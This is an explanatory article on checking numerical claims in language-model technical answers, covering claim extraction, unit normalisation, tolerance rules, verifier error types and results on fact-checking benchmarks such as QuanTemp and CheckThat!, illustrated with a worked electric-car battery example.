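# Verifying numerical and quantitative claims in model-generated technical answers

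## What is a numerical claim, and what does checking one involve?

Numerical claim verification is the branch of fact-checking that tests whether a stated quantity, such as a capacity, price, date, percentage or total, is right. Auditors and journalists have long done this work by hand. Researchers are now trying to automate it, partly because large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) include many figures in their technical answers. A model may have copied a figure from a document, calculated it or guessed it, and a reader usually cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

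A numerical claim is a statement whose truth depends on a stated or implied quantity, date, comparison or calculation. *QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), a collection of real-world claims from fact-checking organisations, uses a nearly identical definition. "Covid-19" contains a number but asserts no quantity, so mentioning it does not make a statement a numerical claim. A claim can also depend on a quantity it does not state. V and colleagues discuss the claim that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, spends four times as much on detaining a person for a year as schools spend on a pupil. This implies that people stay in detention for more than a year, which they generally do not, so the comparison would mislead even if both cost figures were accurate.

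### Why numbers need separate treatment

V and colleagues found that 36% of the check-worthy claims in ClaimBuster, a dataset of statements from US presidential debates, involved numerical quantities. The share should be higher in technical answers.

Numbers can also make a statement more believable in some settings, but the evidence is more mixed than people sometimes suggest. V and colleagues write of a "numeric-truth-effect" and trace it to Sagara's marketing dissertation, *Consumer Understanding and Use of Numeric Information in Product Claims* (2009). Sagara's participants, especially the less numerate ones, accepted false versions of product claims in which "30% of consumers" had become "most consumers". They had failed to take in the number, so this result doesn't show that numbers make claims more believable. Peters, Markowitz and colleagues (2024) tested the effect more directly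 in *Numeric social-media posts engage people with climate science*. They showed 212 people 20 tweets about the consequences of climate change and randomly varied how each tweet expressed them. Participants judged versions with numerals ("58.4%") more trustworthy, more accurate and more likely to come from an expert than versions in words ("more than half"). But in *Are Numbers Not Trusted in a “Post-Truth” Era?*, Du, Zhu and Cheng (2019) gave five groups variations of one news report and found that data made it more credible only when a visualisation came with it. None of these experiments used technical answers written by a model.

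The practical reason to treat numerical claims separately is that the usual checking methods do worse on them. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which sets out the tasks for a fact-checking competition, cites studies in which language models had more trouble verifying numerical claims than other claims. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, a system for checking model-written answers about company filings, sorted claims into six types. Claims that needed arithmetic had the highest error rate, with 28.4% either contradicting the evidence or having none behind them. Guo and colleagues do not think these claims are especially hard to verify, but that most checkers treat every claim alike and so never do the computation needed to check a calculated figure.

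### Looked-up values, calculated values and estimates

Take a short answer about an electric car's battery, of the kind a language model might give:

> A 60 kWh battery pack rated at 400 V holds 150 Ah. Charging it from 10% to 80% at 50 kW takes about 50 minutes and, with 10% of the grid energy lost as heat, draws 46.2 kWh from the grid. At 250 Wh/kg the cells weigh about 240 kg.

The numbers in a technical answer can be looked up, calculated or estimated. A looked-up value is one that a source states directly, such as the voltage on a data sheet. A calculated value is the result of applying a formula to other numbers, called operands, and need not appear in any source. An estimate is a number offered as approximate because its inputs or method are uncertain.

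| Number in the answer | Kind | Basis | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kWh, 400 V | looked-up | the pack's data sheet | as stated |
| 10%, 80%, 50 kW, 10% loss | looked-up | the user's question, as conditions | as stated |
| 250 Wh/kg | looked-up | the cell maker's data sheet | as stated |
| 150 Ah | calculated | 60,000 Wh ÷ 400 V | 150 Ah |
| 46.2 kWh | calculated | 42 kWh ÷ 0.9 | 46.7 kWh |
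| about 50 minutes | estimate | 42 kWh ÷ 50 kW | 50.4 minutes |
| about 240 kg | estimate | 60,000 Wh ÷ 250 Wh/kg | 240 kg |

The charging conditions, such as charging from 10% to 80%, are a slightly odd case of looked-up values because they come from the question and not from a reference work. A checker can only confirm that the answer keeps to them.

One number is wrong. Charging from 10% to 80% adds 70% of 60 kWh to the battery, or 42 kWh. The heat loss is 10% of what comes from the grid, so those 42 kWh are the remaining 90%, and the grid must supply

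42 kWh ÷ 0.9 = 46.7 kWh.

The model multiplied 42 by 1.1 instead, which gives 46.2. That would be right if the loss were 10% of the energy reaching the battery, but in the answer it is 10% of the grid energy. The mistake is easy to make, and it is hard to spot because the two results differ by less than half a kilowatt-hour.

Both estimates are sound under certain assumptions. The charge takes about 50 minutes if a constant 50 kW reaches the battery. If 50 kW is the power at the grid connection, only 45 kW reaches the battery, and the charge takes 56 minutes. Real chargers also slow down as a battery fills, so the word "about" is justified. The division that gives 240 kg is exact, but energy density varies between cell designs, so the result is no more reliable than the 250 Wh/kg figure used to calculate it.

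### The steps of a check

According to V and colleagues, automated fact-checking normally detects claims, retrieves evidence and then predicts a verdict. For numerical claims, calculation often has to replace retrieved evidence, and the verdict depends on comparing two values. A verifier is the program, model or combination of both that produces the verdict.

A verifier first extracts each claim and stores it as a claim record with six fields: the value, the unit, what is measured, the conditions, the relation and the origin. For the faulty figure, the value is 46.2, the unit is kWh, and the quantity measured is energy drawn from the grid. The conditions are a charge from 10% to 80% with 10% of the grid energy lost, and the number cannot be checked without them. The relation is "equals" (it could have been "at least" or "about"), and the origin is a calculation.

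The verifier then needs a reference value to compare with the stated number. It finds a source if the value was looked up, or recomputes the value if it was calculated. In a simple example from *VeriFin*, a verifier for figures from company filings, the question is what Apple's total operating expenses were in the 2025 financial year. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) removed the total from the evidence but left its two components, $34,550 million and $27,601 million, so a verifier has to add them to get $62,151 million.

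Hall and colleagues take the formula from the question, from calculation rules that the company filed, or from a documented definition, and never from the answer under test. This matters a great deal because a program that re-runs the model's own calculation in the battery example gets 42 × 1.1 = 46.2 and finds no error. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts 190 wrong answers by AI agents to financial questions according to the earliest cause of the error. Only two were caused by an arithmetic error, a sign error or a broken accounting identity. In 145 cases the evidence was missing, wrong or did not support the figure, and in 32 the agent had used a wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation, as in the battery example. A single call to a language model assigned each category and no human validated the results, so the exact split deserves some caution, but the first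 group would still be a small minority even if a good many answers were misclassified.

Then the verifier compares the two values. Exact equality would be too strict, since people round, so it needs a tolerance: the largest difference from the reference value that still counts as correct. Many checkers express this as a relative error, the absolute difference between stated and reference value divided by the absolute reference value:

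relative error = |stated − reference| ÷ |reference|.

For the grid energy, the error is exactly 1%, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Whether the verifier catches it therefore depends on its tolerance. Guo and colleagues allow 0.5% on recomputed figures, which would catch the error. Hall and colleagues allow half a unit in the last reported digit, here 0.05 kWh, which would also catch it. When Guan and colleagues labelled answers for two of their test sets, they counted a value as correct if it was within 1% or one unit of the reference, so 46.2 kWh would pass. The wording of the claim can also matter. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a protocol for tying the figures in a model's output to data, has a separate matching rule for numbers that follow a word such as "about".

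Finally, the verifier accepts the claim if the values agree within the tolerance, rejects it if they do not, and abstains if it has no trustworthy reference value.

### How a verifier can be wrong

A false accept is a wrong claim that the verifier accepts, as when it passes the 46.2 kWh figure. A false reject is a correct claim that it rejects. A verifier that took 50 kW as the power at the grid connection would calculate 56 minutes and might reject the correct answer, "about 50 minutes". Hall and colleagues found similar rejections in their own system. In one case, its arithmetic was right, but it had tested a correct answer for the 2025 financial year against facts from 2026.

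An abstention is a verifier's refusal to decide because it cannot establish the facts or the formula. A verifier may abstain on the 250 Wh/kg figure, since the answer names no cell and so no data sheet can settle the matter. Abstention is not an error in the same sense, but someone else must then check the number or do without it. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of programs that check citations, distinguishes a tool that abstains because its databases hold no matching record from a language model that abstains because it will not commit to a verdict. The second kind can vary with the wording of the prompt, which moved the share of "uncertain" verdicts from one Claude model from 2.0% to 8.7%. A system can also abstain when the evidence is available. In several of the abstentions that Hall and colleagues reviewed, the values were in the filing, but the system had failed to connect them to the terms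 in the question.

"False positive" can mean opposite things in different papers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifiers in model training, reports 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for one language-model verifier on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. There, a false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. Guo and colleagues built an error detector, so their false positives are correct claims that the detector flagged. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this confusion.

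Reducing false accepts tends to increase false rejects. A verifier that rejects everything makes no false accepts, but it is useless. Guan and colleagues compared their system with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, the evidence and the answer and gives a verdict. On 357 answers from financial agents, 190 of them wrong, the judge accepted 120 wrong answers and rejected 12 correct ones. Their own system accepted only 21 wrong answers, but it rejected 65 correct ones and abstained on 67 answers. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was 56.4% for the judge and 76.7% for their system. The published counts also imply that the judge accepted 155 of the 167 correct answers, while their system accepted 69. The comparison was not quite even, because the judge could not read the filing tables behind the agents' tools.

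Accepting fewer wrong answers does not always mean rejecting so many correct ones. On 600 questions about subtotals in company accounts, with answers from the model Qwen3-30B, Hall and colleagues report that an LLM judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 correct ones. Their system accepted no wrong answers and 304 correct ones, though it still rejected 63 that were correct. The test favoured their system because they had built the questions from calculation rules that the companies filed in machine-readable form, and those same rules are among the sources their verifier consults. Few technical answers can be checked against filed rules like these; charging losses, for example, have no officially filed formula.

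How serious each error is depends on what the check is for. A check can help a reader decide which figures to rely on, or it can score models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. It can also supply a training reward, the score that determines which answers a model learns to produce more often. In that case, a false accept reinforces the mistake.

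## How are quantities extracted from a technical answer?

Before a verifier can test the battery answer, an extractor has to turn its three sentences into claim records. The extractor is usually a language model, and its mistakes are easy to overlook. It may miss a number, which then goes unchecked, or it may copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong thing, so that the verifier tests a claim that isn't in the answer.

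### Finding the numbers

The extractor first looks for quantitative segments, each of which is a number with its unit and sometimes an approximator, such as "roughly", or a trend word, such as "increases". The battery answer contains eleven segments if "10% to 80%" counts as two.

V and colleagues found these segments by parsing the grammar of each sentence. Their program builds a tree of the sentence's nested phrases and labels each word with its part of speech. It then moves up the tree from each cardinal number to the surrounding noun phrase and extracts that whole phrase. Using the whole phrase helps exclude expressions such as "the one and only", where "one" isn't a quantity.

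"Covid-19" still got through, so V and colleagues kept a claim only if it had more than one quantitative segment, not counting nouns of this sort. They then checked 1,000 claims from the dataset themselves and judged the method 95% accurate. The sample contained only claims that the method had kept, so the figure doesn't measure how many numerical claims it discarded. Losing some claims matters little when building a dataset, but a verifier can't use the same rule, because "the pack weighs 240 kg" has only one quantity and would go unchecked.

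Language models can find claims without a grammar tree, but they tend to miss more as the text gets longer. *ATOM* (2025), a system that turns text into a database of dated facts, tested five models on passages of increasing length. Coverage fell for almost all of them, and keeping it above 80% required passages of fewer than 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. Claude Sonnet 4 still did well on longer passages when it only had to list simple facts, but it too got worse when it had to produce structured records with start and end times. However, splitting an answer into short pieces may separate a number from the conditions it depends on.

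Newer models still miss some claims. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) tested models against claims marked by human annotators. GPT-6 Luna found 45% to 80% of the marked claims, depending on the category, and Gemma 4 31B found 58% to 92%. Models also merged separate claims or left out part of one. The claims were not specifically numerical, and digits are easier to spot than claims made only in words, so coverage of figures may well be better. A simple program can list every string of digits in an answer, so that each must have either a record or a reason for leaving it out.

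### Filling in the claim record

The claim record has six fields, but some of them need more detail for a calculated value. "What is measured" covers both a quantity and the object it belongs to. The relation may come with an approximator, and a calculated origin needs a list of operands. Here is the full record for the claim about grid energy:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 46.2, given to one decimal place |
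| Unit | kWh |
| Quantity measured | energy drawn from the grid |
| Object | the 60 kWh battery pack ("it" in the sentence) |
| Conditions | charging from 10% to 80% of capacity, with 10% of the grid energy lost as heat |
| Relation | equals |
| Approximator | none |
| Origin | calculated |
| Operands | capacity: 60 kWh; starting charge: 10% of capacity; final charge: 80% of capacity; loss: 10% of grid energy |

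Much of this information is not next to the number. The capacity comes from the previous sentence. The word "about" is in the same sentence as 46.2 kWh, but it describes the charging time. The figure 10% appears twice, once as a share of the battery's capacity and once as a share of the grid energy, so each operand has to be recorded with its meaning. The record has no formula because the verifier has to get that from a source other than the answer.

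The text does not always name each field explicitly. For example, "The cells weigh about 240 kg" gives a mass without using the word "mass". *Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements* (2025), a pair of datasets for training extractors, therefore lets the measured property be explicit or implicit.

Records for other subjects need different fields. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) proposes a record for medical findings that adds the population, the comparison group and the uncertainty. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, extracted claims from cancer studies and recorded which patients each figure covered, its denominator and the statistical model that produced it. If a paper left out a detail needed to redo the calculation, the extracting model had to note that the source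 did not specify it. The battery answer needs a similar note that it does not specify where the 50 kW is measured.

Models are much better at copying a number than at working out what it refers to. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MeasHalu* on 135 passages from recent scientific papers, chosen for their unfamiliar units and complicated expressions. They scored each field by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of extracted items that are right) and recall (the share of items in the text that the model found). Two people also annotated every passage independently, and the last column gives their agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

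| Field | GPT-5, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity (number with unit) | 0.750 | 0.827 | 0.921 |
| Unit alone | 0.759 | 0.832 | not reported |
| Modifier, such as a mark that the value is a range | 0.458 | 0.444 | not reported |
| Measured object | 0.435 | 0.472 | 0.639 |
| Measured property | 0.303 | 0.402 | 0.584 |
| Qualifier, such as a condition | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.416 |

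The scores for conditions are very low, but the annotators did not agree very well about them either. The scoring was also strict, and "respect to earth" counted as a complete miss if the annotators had marked "with respect to earth". When Huang and colleagues gave credit for partial overlaps on an older set of passages, their specially trained model's score on qualifiers rose from 0.170 to 0.315, which is still poor. Both models in the table date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

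*Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026) reports higher figures from a manual check of 120 extracted records. The value and the unit were each correct in 94.2% of them, but only 84.2% were correct in every field. The check covered only records the model had produced, so it could not count measurements the model had missed.

The condition a number applies to can be hard to recognise, even when both are in the same sentence. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) describes a passage in which an alloy's hardness rises from 330 HV (a hardness unit) in the "solutionized condition" to 380 HV after 50 hours of aging. The model extracted both values correctly but assigned the 330 HV to an intermediate stage, because it did not treat "solutionized" as zero hours of aging.

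### What splitting a sentence can lose

Fact-checking systems often split an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each assert one thing. A careless split of the battery answer might produce "charging takes about 50 minutes", "10% of the energy becomes heat" and "charging draws 46.2 kWh from the grid".

Nobody can check the last of these as it stands. A full charge with the same loss would draw 60 ÷ 0.9 = 66.7 kWh, and a charge from 10% to 80% with no loss would draw 42 kWh. A verifier that assumed either would reject the claim for the wrong reason. Worse, shortening "10% of the grid energy" to "10% of the energy" hides the mistake, because 46.2 kWh is correct under one reading of the shorter phrase.

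Percentages seem to be especially hard to extract correctly. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Says Otherwise*, built a program that splits compound sentences about data, replaces pronouns with names, restores omitted details such as the year, and turns each claim into a structured record. When they tested the final conversion on 400 claims, GPT-4 got the whole record right 89.5% of the time, but only 45% of the time for claims about proportions. One such claim was that, in 2013, 75.59% of the budget for Italian films went to films rated above 6. The record must include the year, the country and the rating, and show which of them define the total and which define the part. Fu and colleagues generated the claims from templates and had a GPT model paraphrase them, so real sentences would probably be harder, although current models are also much stronger than GPT-4.

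The usual remedy is to repeat the context in every claim. Liu and colleagues split a finding about the age at diagnosis of women with a rare breast cancer (mean 63, median 62, range 33 to 97) into three claims, each of which starts by naming the cancer and the patients. The equivalent for the battery would be "charging the 60 kWh pack from 10% to 80%, with 10% of the grid energy lost as heat, draws 46.2 kWh from the grid", which is clumsy but which a verifier can check.

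A claim can be faithful to the answer and still lack the context it needs. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces an extractor called Claimify and reports that the source text entailed 99% of the claims it produced. "Charging draws 46.2 kWh" would arguably pass that test, since the answer asserts it. The paper therefore also measures whether claims omit context that would change the verdict, and Claimify was the least likely to do so of the methods compared. Claimify also identifies sentences that remain ambiguous even in context.

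### Linking a calculated value to its operands

In the battery answer, 150 Ah, 50 minutes, 46.2 kWh and 240 kg are all calculated from the 60 kWh capacity. If the capacity is wrong, all four are likely to be wrong too, even if the arithmetic is correct. Links between the records let a verifier check the capacity first and report one mistake instead of five.

Researchers have built similar links between the steps of a mathematical argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) represents each claim as a point in a graph, with arrows leading to it from the earlier claims that support it. GPT-4o draws the graph, so the links can be wrong.

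The extractor should keep the link between a result and the step it depends on, even when the reasoning is bad. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) includes this rule in its prompt, with an example that asks for the sum of the zeros of x² + 2x + 15. The sample answer factorises the expression as (x + 3)(x − 5), gets zeros of −3 and 5, and adds them to get 2. The factorisation is wrong because it multiplies out to x² − 2x − 15, but the 2 still depends on it. Without the link, a checker could find that the 2 was wrong but could not trace the error to the factorisation.

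The extractor should also avoid doing its own calculations. In another case from *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*, a passage gave an alloy's base strength as 165 MPa and the contribution from small particles as 244.3 MPa. The model added the two and recorded 409 MPa as an experimental result. Unwanted inferences of this kind made up 12.5% of the 40 errors the paper analysed. In a fact-checking system, such an error would be worse than missing a number, because the verifier would check a claim the extractor had introduced instead of one made in the answer.

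### Putting numbers into a common form

A program can compare two numbers only if they use the same scale and notation. Converting them to a common form is known as normalisation, and it has some well-known traps:

| As written | Normalised | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 34,550 in a table headed "$ millions" | $34,550,000,000 | ignoring the heading makes the figure a million times too small |
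| "from 10% to 80%" | 0.10 and 0.80 of capacity | the rise is 70 percentage points, but 700% of the starting level |
| "an 8% loss", or `loss = 0.08` in code | 0.08 | comparing 8 with 0.08 produces a false mismatch |
| "half an hour" | 30 minutes | a search for digits misses it |
| "46,2 kWh" in a German answer | 46.2 kWh | treating the comma as a thousands separator gives 462 |
| `capacity_wh = 6e4` in code | 60 kWh | the unit appears only in the variable's name |

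Some notation is ambiguous without context. "1.500" means 1.5 in English and 1,500 in German, so the extractor has to check how other numbers in the answer are written. Signs can be ambiguous too. Liu and colleagues tell their model to store "decreased by 5%" as 5 and "the annual change was −5%" as −5. Otherwise, a correct figure could fail because one record gives the size of a decrease and the other gives the signed change.

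It is safer to have the model copy the number and unit as written and let a program do the conversion. In *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to collect the spacing of crystal structures from over 2,000 publications and report it in ångströms. When a source used nanometres, the model sometimes copied the number without multiplying it by ten, even though the prompt told it to convert units. This left 21 entries near 0.3 Å among the 4,648 it extracted. These errors were easy to notice because no crystal has a spacing that small, but many unit errors in a technical answer would look plausible. Keeping the original text also preserves the number of decimal places, which shows how precisely the answer states the value.

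In a table, the information needed to interpret a number may be spread out, with the unit in a column heading, the object in a row label and an important condition in a footnote. In the polymer records, the model sometimes reduced an equation to a single coefficient, omitting that the value changes with another variable. In code, a number may be an input, a result or a loop counter, and only inputs and results belong in a claim record.

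### Which numbers to skip

Many numbers, such as step numbers and software versions, are labels or parts of names. Huang and colleagues penalise their model during training for extracting the 4 in "Fig. 4", and they count the 4 in "4S RNA", a type of molecule, as the same kind of error. Such numbers may still belong in the record. In "USB 3.2 supports up to 20 Gbit/s", the 3.2 is not a quantity to verify, but the verifier needs it in the object field to identify the standard.

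Figures repeated from the question also require no search for evidence, because they serve only as conditions. Four of the eleven numbers in the battery answer are of this kind (the two charge levels, the charging power and the 10% loss), which leaves seven to check. Liu and colleagues make much the same distinction for research papers, recording study years and age limits as context unless the paper presents one of them as a result.

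It is less clear whether to extract hypothetical numbers. *DecMetrics* (2025), a method for scoring extracted claims, warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as factual claims could penalise a model unfairly. This warning makes sense for a supposition such as "suppose the loss were 20%". But if the answer adds that the charge would then draw 52.5 kWh, a verifier can check that figure by calculating 42 ÷ 0.8 = 52.5. Much of the help people want from technical answers takes this form, so skipping every hypothetical would leave out a lot of checkable arithmetic.

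### Leaving the comparison to code

Once both values are in comparable records, code can check whether they match without a language model. Liu and colleagues had an AI agent try to reproduce 2,190 claims from 20 published studies, using data from a US cancer registry. A second model read the agent's report and judged whether its method was valid. For numerical claims, the second model also extracted the value, the unit and the relation, such as "equals" or "at most". Ordinary code then calculated the error and used fixed thresholds to decide whether the numbers agreed. The second model's instructions did not allow it to do either step.

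With this arrangement, the same extracted values always produce the same numerical verdict. The researchers can also change the thresholds later and rerun the comparison on the saved records without calling the model again. The relation matters because "less than 1%" and "1%" need different tests. A result of 0.4% satisfies the first but is far from the second.

Code can still produce a wrong result if the extracted record is wrong. Of the 420 claims the system marked as not reproduced, Liu and colleagues suspected that 20 had failed because of errors in their own extraction or grading. They classified only the failures, so this count would not include extraction errors that made a wrong result look right.

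## What do numerical fact-checking datasets measure, and how well do systems do on them?

Once an extractor has produced a claim record, a verifier has to find evidence and reach a verdict. Researchers measure how well verifiers do this by testing them on claims that someone has already checked. Most have taken these claims from professional fact-checkers, who publish a verdict on each claim and their reasons for it. These datasets are large and the claims are real, but they mostly concern politics and the news, and the task they test is rather different from checking technical answers.

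### QuanTemp

V and colleagues built QuanTemp from Google's database of published fact-checks. They started with 278,636 and kept the 139,926 in English, which came from 45 organisations. They then used a grammar-based search to find claims containing quantities, which left 15,514. PolitiFact, a US site that checks politicians' statements, supplied about a quarter of these claims.

Each organisation has its own rating scale, so V and colleagues converted every verdict to True, False or Conflicting and dropped claims whose verdict was unclear. "Conflicting" mostly means a claim is partly right. About 58% of the claims are False, 23% Conflicting and 19% True, because fact-checkers concentrate on false information.

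V and colleagues also sorted the claims into four categories:

| Category | Share | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 47.07% | Ohio has 7.2% unemployment, but over 10% counting people who have stopped looking for work |
| Temporal | 27.03% | A 1974 comedy film inspired the title of an Aerosmith song |
| Interval | 15.19% | The average homeowner in Austin pays about $1,300 to $1,400 towards schools elsewhere |
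| Comparison | 10.60% | One body recorded 20 times more adverse reactions to Covid vaccines than the government regulator |

A classifier assigned the categories. Two annotators reviewed 250 of its decisions and agreed with 199, so the shares are approximate.

To collect evidence, V and colleagues searched Google for each claim and for questions that a language model had generated from it, taking the top ten results for each query. They removed results from over 150 fact-checking sites, since a page that states the verdict would give the answer away. This produced 423,320 snippets, or short extracts from web pages. Many come from Wikipedia or government sites, but 4,967 come from Quora, where anyone can answer a question.

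Their verifier has three steps, none of which does arithmetic. It first searches the snippets with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. A second model then reorders the top 100 and keeps the best three. Finally, a classifier reads the claim and the three snippets and chooses a label. For most experiments the classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which V and colleagues trained on 9,935 of the claims and tested on 2,495.

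The usual score is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A program that always answers "False" is correct on about 57% of the test claims, but its macro-F1 is only 24.21 because its F1 is 72.64 for False and zero for the other two labels.

The best system in the 2024 paper scored 58.32. Its classifier was a version of RoBERTa already trained on numerical questions about financial reports. To see how much of the shortfall came from search, V and colleagues also gave a classifier gold evidence (evidence known to be sufficient). They used the paragraphs in which the fact-checkers had justified their verdicts. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier scored 57.12 with retrieved snippets and 62.85 with these paragraphs. The improvement is surprisingly small, given that the paragraphs explain what is right or wrong about the claim.

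Larger models did worse at the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 47.00 with retrieved snippets and a few worked examples, and GPT-4 scored 36.50. All of these models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. V and colleagues don't report a human score on the task. Because the labels were converted from 45 organisations' ratings, even a very careful reader would probably fall some way short of 100.

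When V and colleagues trained the classifier on a mixture of numerical and other claims, its score with gold evidence fell from 62.85 to 58.66, which also supports treating numerical claims separately.

### Splitting a claim to search for evidence

A claim makes a poor search query if its truth depends on facts it doesn't mention. Claim decomposition is meant to help by breaking the claim into questions or smaller claims and searching for each one. V and colleagues compared two methods, both using GPT-3.5 Turbo. ClaimDecomp generates yes-or-no questions, including questions about what the claim implies. ProgramFC generates a short list of steps, each with a statement to verify. V and colleagues allowed three snippets per claim whichever method they used, so any gain from decomposition could not be due to a larger number of snippets.

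ClaimDecomp improved the score in every category, but by very different amounts:

| Category | Macro-F1, whole claim as query | Macro-F1, ClaimDecomp | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 49.55 | 53.34 | 3.79 |
| Temporal | 60.29 | 61.46 | 1.17 |
| Interval | 48.84 | 56.02 | 7.18 |
| Comparison | 40.72 | 53.59 | 12.87 |
| All claims | 52.48 | 57.12 | 4.64 |

The large gain on comparisons makes sense. The claim about adverse reactions depends on two counts, which may well be on different web pages. Asking separate questions can find each count, while searching for the whole claim works best if someone has already written a page comparing the two.

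ProgramFC gained less than a point overall, and V and colleagues show that it could split a claim too much or too little. In one case, it split into three fragments the claim that US discretionary spending had risen by over 20% in two years without the stimulus, and by over 80% with it. In the published example, one fragment ends at "over 20-some", before the word "percent", and another is missing the word "stimulus", so it is unclear what to exclude. The system wrongly judged the claim True.

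The other claim was that families making $86,000 would pay an average of $794 more under a Republican tax plan. ProgramFC didn't split the claim, and the system answered "Conflicting". With ClaimDecomp's questions, it correctly answered "False". The $794 figure is accurate, but it is the average increase for 8 million households, and most households in that income range would see no increase. In a claim record, the error would be in the object field, not the value. Technical answers can contain the same kind of error, for instance when they quote a figure for one version of a component as if it applied to all versions.

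### How much a classifier can guess without evidence

QuanTemp's searches had no date limit, so some of the evidence appeared after the claim was made. Someone checking a new claim would not have such evidence. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, kept the QuanTemp claims but collected new evidence only from pages published before each claim. The new version, QuanTemp++, has about 165,700 evidence records.

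V and colleagues also changed the queries to resemble a fact-checker's own searches. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo read each claim together with the fact-checker's article, which shows what its author had to look up, and write up to ten queries. An average of 6.76 remained after they removed repetitive or irrelevant ones. Their example is a claim that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, broke election rules by addressing a rally in Howrah on 6 April 2021. The rules forbid campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, called the silence period, and Howrah voted on 10 April, so he had not broken them. A checker needs the date of the vote and the length of the silence period, neither of which is in the claim, and then has to calculate the time between the rally and the vote. The queries include one about the election in Howrah and one about the silence period.

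A verifier could not use these queries on a new claim, because no fact-checker would have written an article about it yet. Results with them show roughly how much a verifier could gain from better search. V and colleagues therefore trained a small model to write similar queries from the claim alone. It scored 57.28, compared with 55.28 for searching with the whole claim and 56.51 for ClaimDecomp. ClaimDecomp's gain over searching with the whole claim was only 1.23 points, much less than on the original evidence, although the search program was also different.

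The most useful result in the paper is a control. V and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on the claims and their labels without showing it any evidence, and it still scored 50.67:

| What the classifier saw besides the claim | F1, True | F1, False | F1, Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers "False") | 0 | 72.64 | 0 | 24.21 |
| Nothing (trained on claims and labels) | 24.71 | 79.93 | 47.37 | 50.67 |
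| Snippets found by searching for the whole claim | 53.38 | 81.46 | 31.02 | 55.28 |
| Snippets collected with fact-checker-style queries | 47.76 | 79.92 | 49.67 | 59.11 |
| The fact-checkers' own justifications | 56.86 | 82.92 | 48.79 | 62.85 |

With snippets collected using fact-checker-style queries, the classifier scored 59.11, which is 34.9 points above always answering "False". It could gain 26.5 of those points, or about three quarters, from the wording of the claims alone, presumably because it had learned which kinds of claim tend to be false, such as rumours about celebrities or vaccines. V and colleagues present the comparison as a success for their evidence, since 59.11 is a relative improvement of about 16% over the claim-only score and is not far below the score with the fact-checkers' justifications. That is fair, but the claim-only result also means that a system scoring around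 50 on these claims may not have verified anything. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower than that, 47.00, on the original QuanTemp with evidence.

The evidence helped the classifier almost entirely on True claims. The classifier did equally well on False claims without it, and did much worse on Conflicting claims when given snippets found by searching for the whole claim.

Better search also improved the verdicts less than one might expect. The fact-checker-style queries raised the share of relevant records in the first ten results from 32% to 54%, but macro-F1 only from 55.28 to 58.92. V and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' weak grasp of numbers. Another possibility is that, because a classifier can score fairly well using a claim's wording alone, it learns to rely on the wording and makes little use of the evidence. Tests that alter the numbers in QuanTemp claims can help distinguish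 these explanations.

### The CheckThat! competitions

CheckThat! is an annual fact-checking competition held as part of CLEF, a European conference on information retrieval. In 2025, one of its tasks used QuanTemp's training claims and a larger English test set of 3,656 claims, with further sets in Spanish and Arabic. Teams received each claim with 100 snippets and had to return a label. V, Setty and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*, report that 13 teams took part and that a team called LIS won in all three languages:

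| Language | LIS, macro-F1 | Second-placed team, macro-F1 | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.54 | 55.70 | True, False, Conflicting |
| Spanish | 50.34 | 35.95 | True, False, Conflicting |
| Arabic | 96.15 | 63.52 | True, False |

LIS used one language model to write questions about each claim, another to find evidence, and a third, with 24 billion parameters and trained on the task, to choose the label. In English, LIS was the only team to beat the organisers' earlier baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant. The organisers call the Arabic result surprisingly high and attribute it partly to the missing Conflicting label, the hardest to predict, and partly to better search and the training of the final model. The missing label can't be the whole explanation, because the second-placed team had the same two labels to choose from and scored 63.52.

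Results a team reports on its own validation data deserve particular caution. Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, trained a Llama model that reached a macro-F1 of 0.945 on claims they had held back from training. On the competition's test set, it scored 0.42, barely better than the 0.40 the same model achieved without training on the task. The 0.945 also seems to be a miscalculation, because the three label scores behind it (0.899, 0.930 and 0.823) average 0.884. The test score is less than half of either figure.

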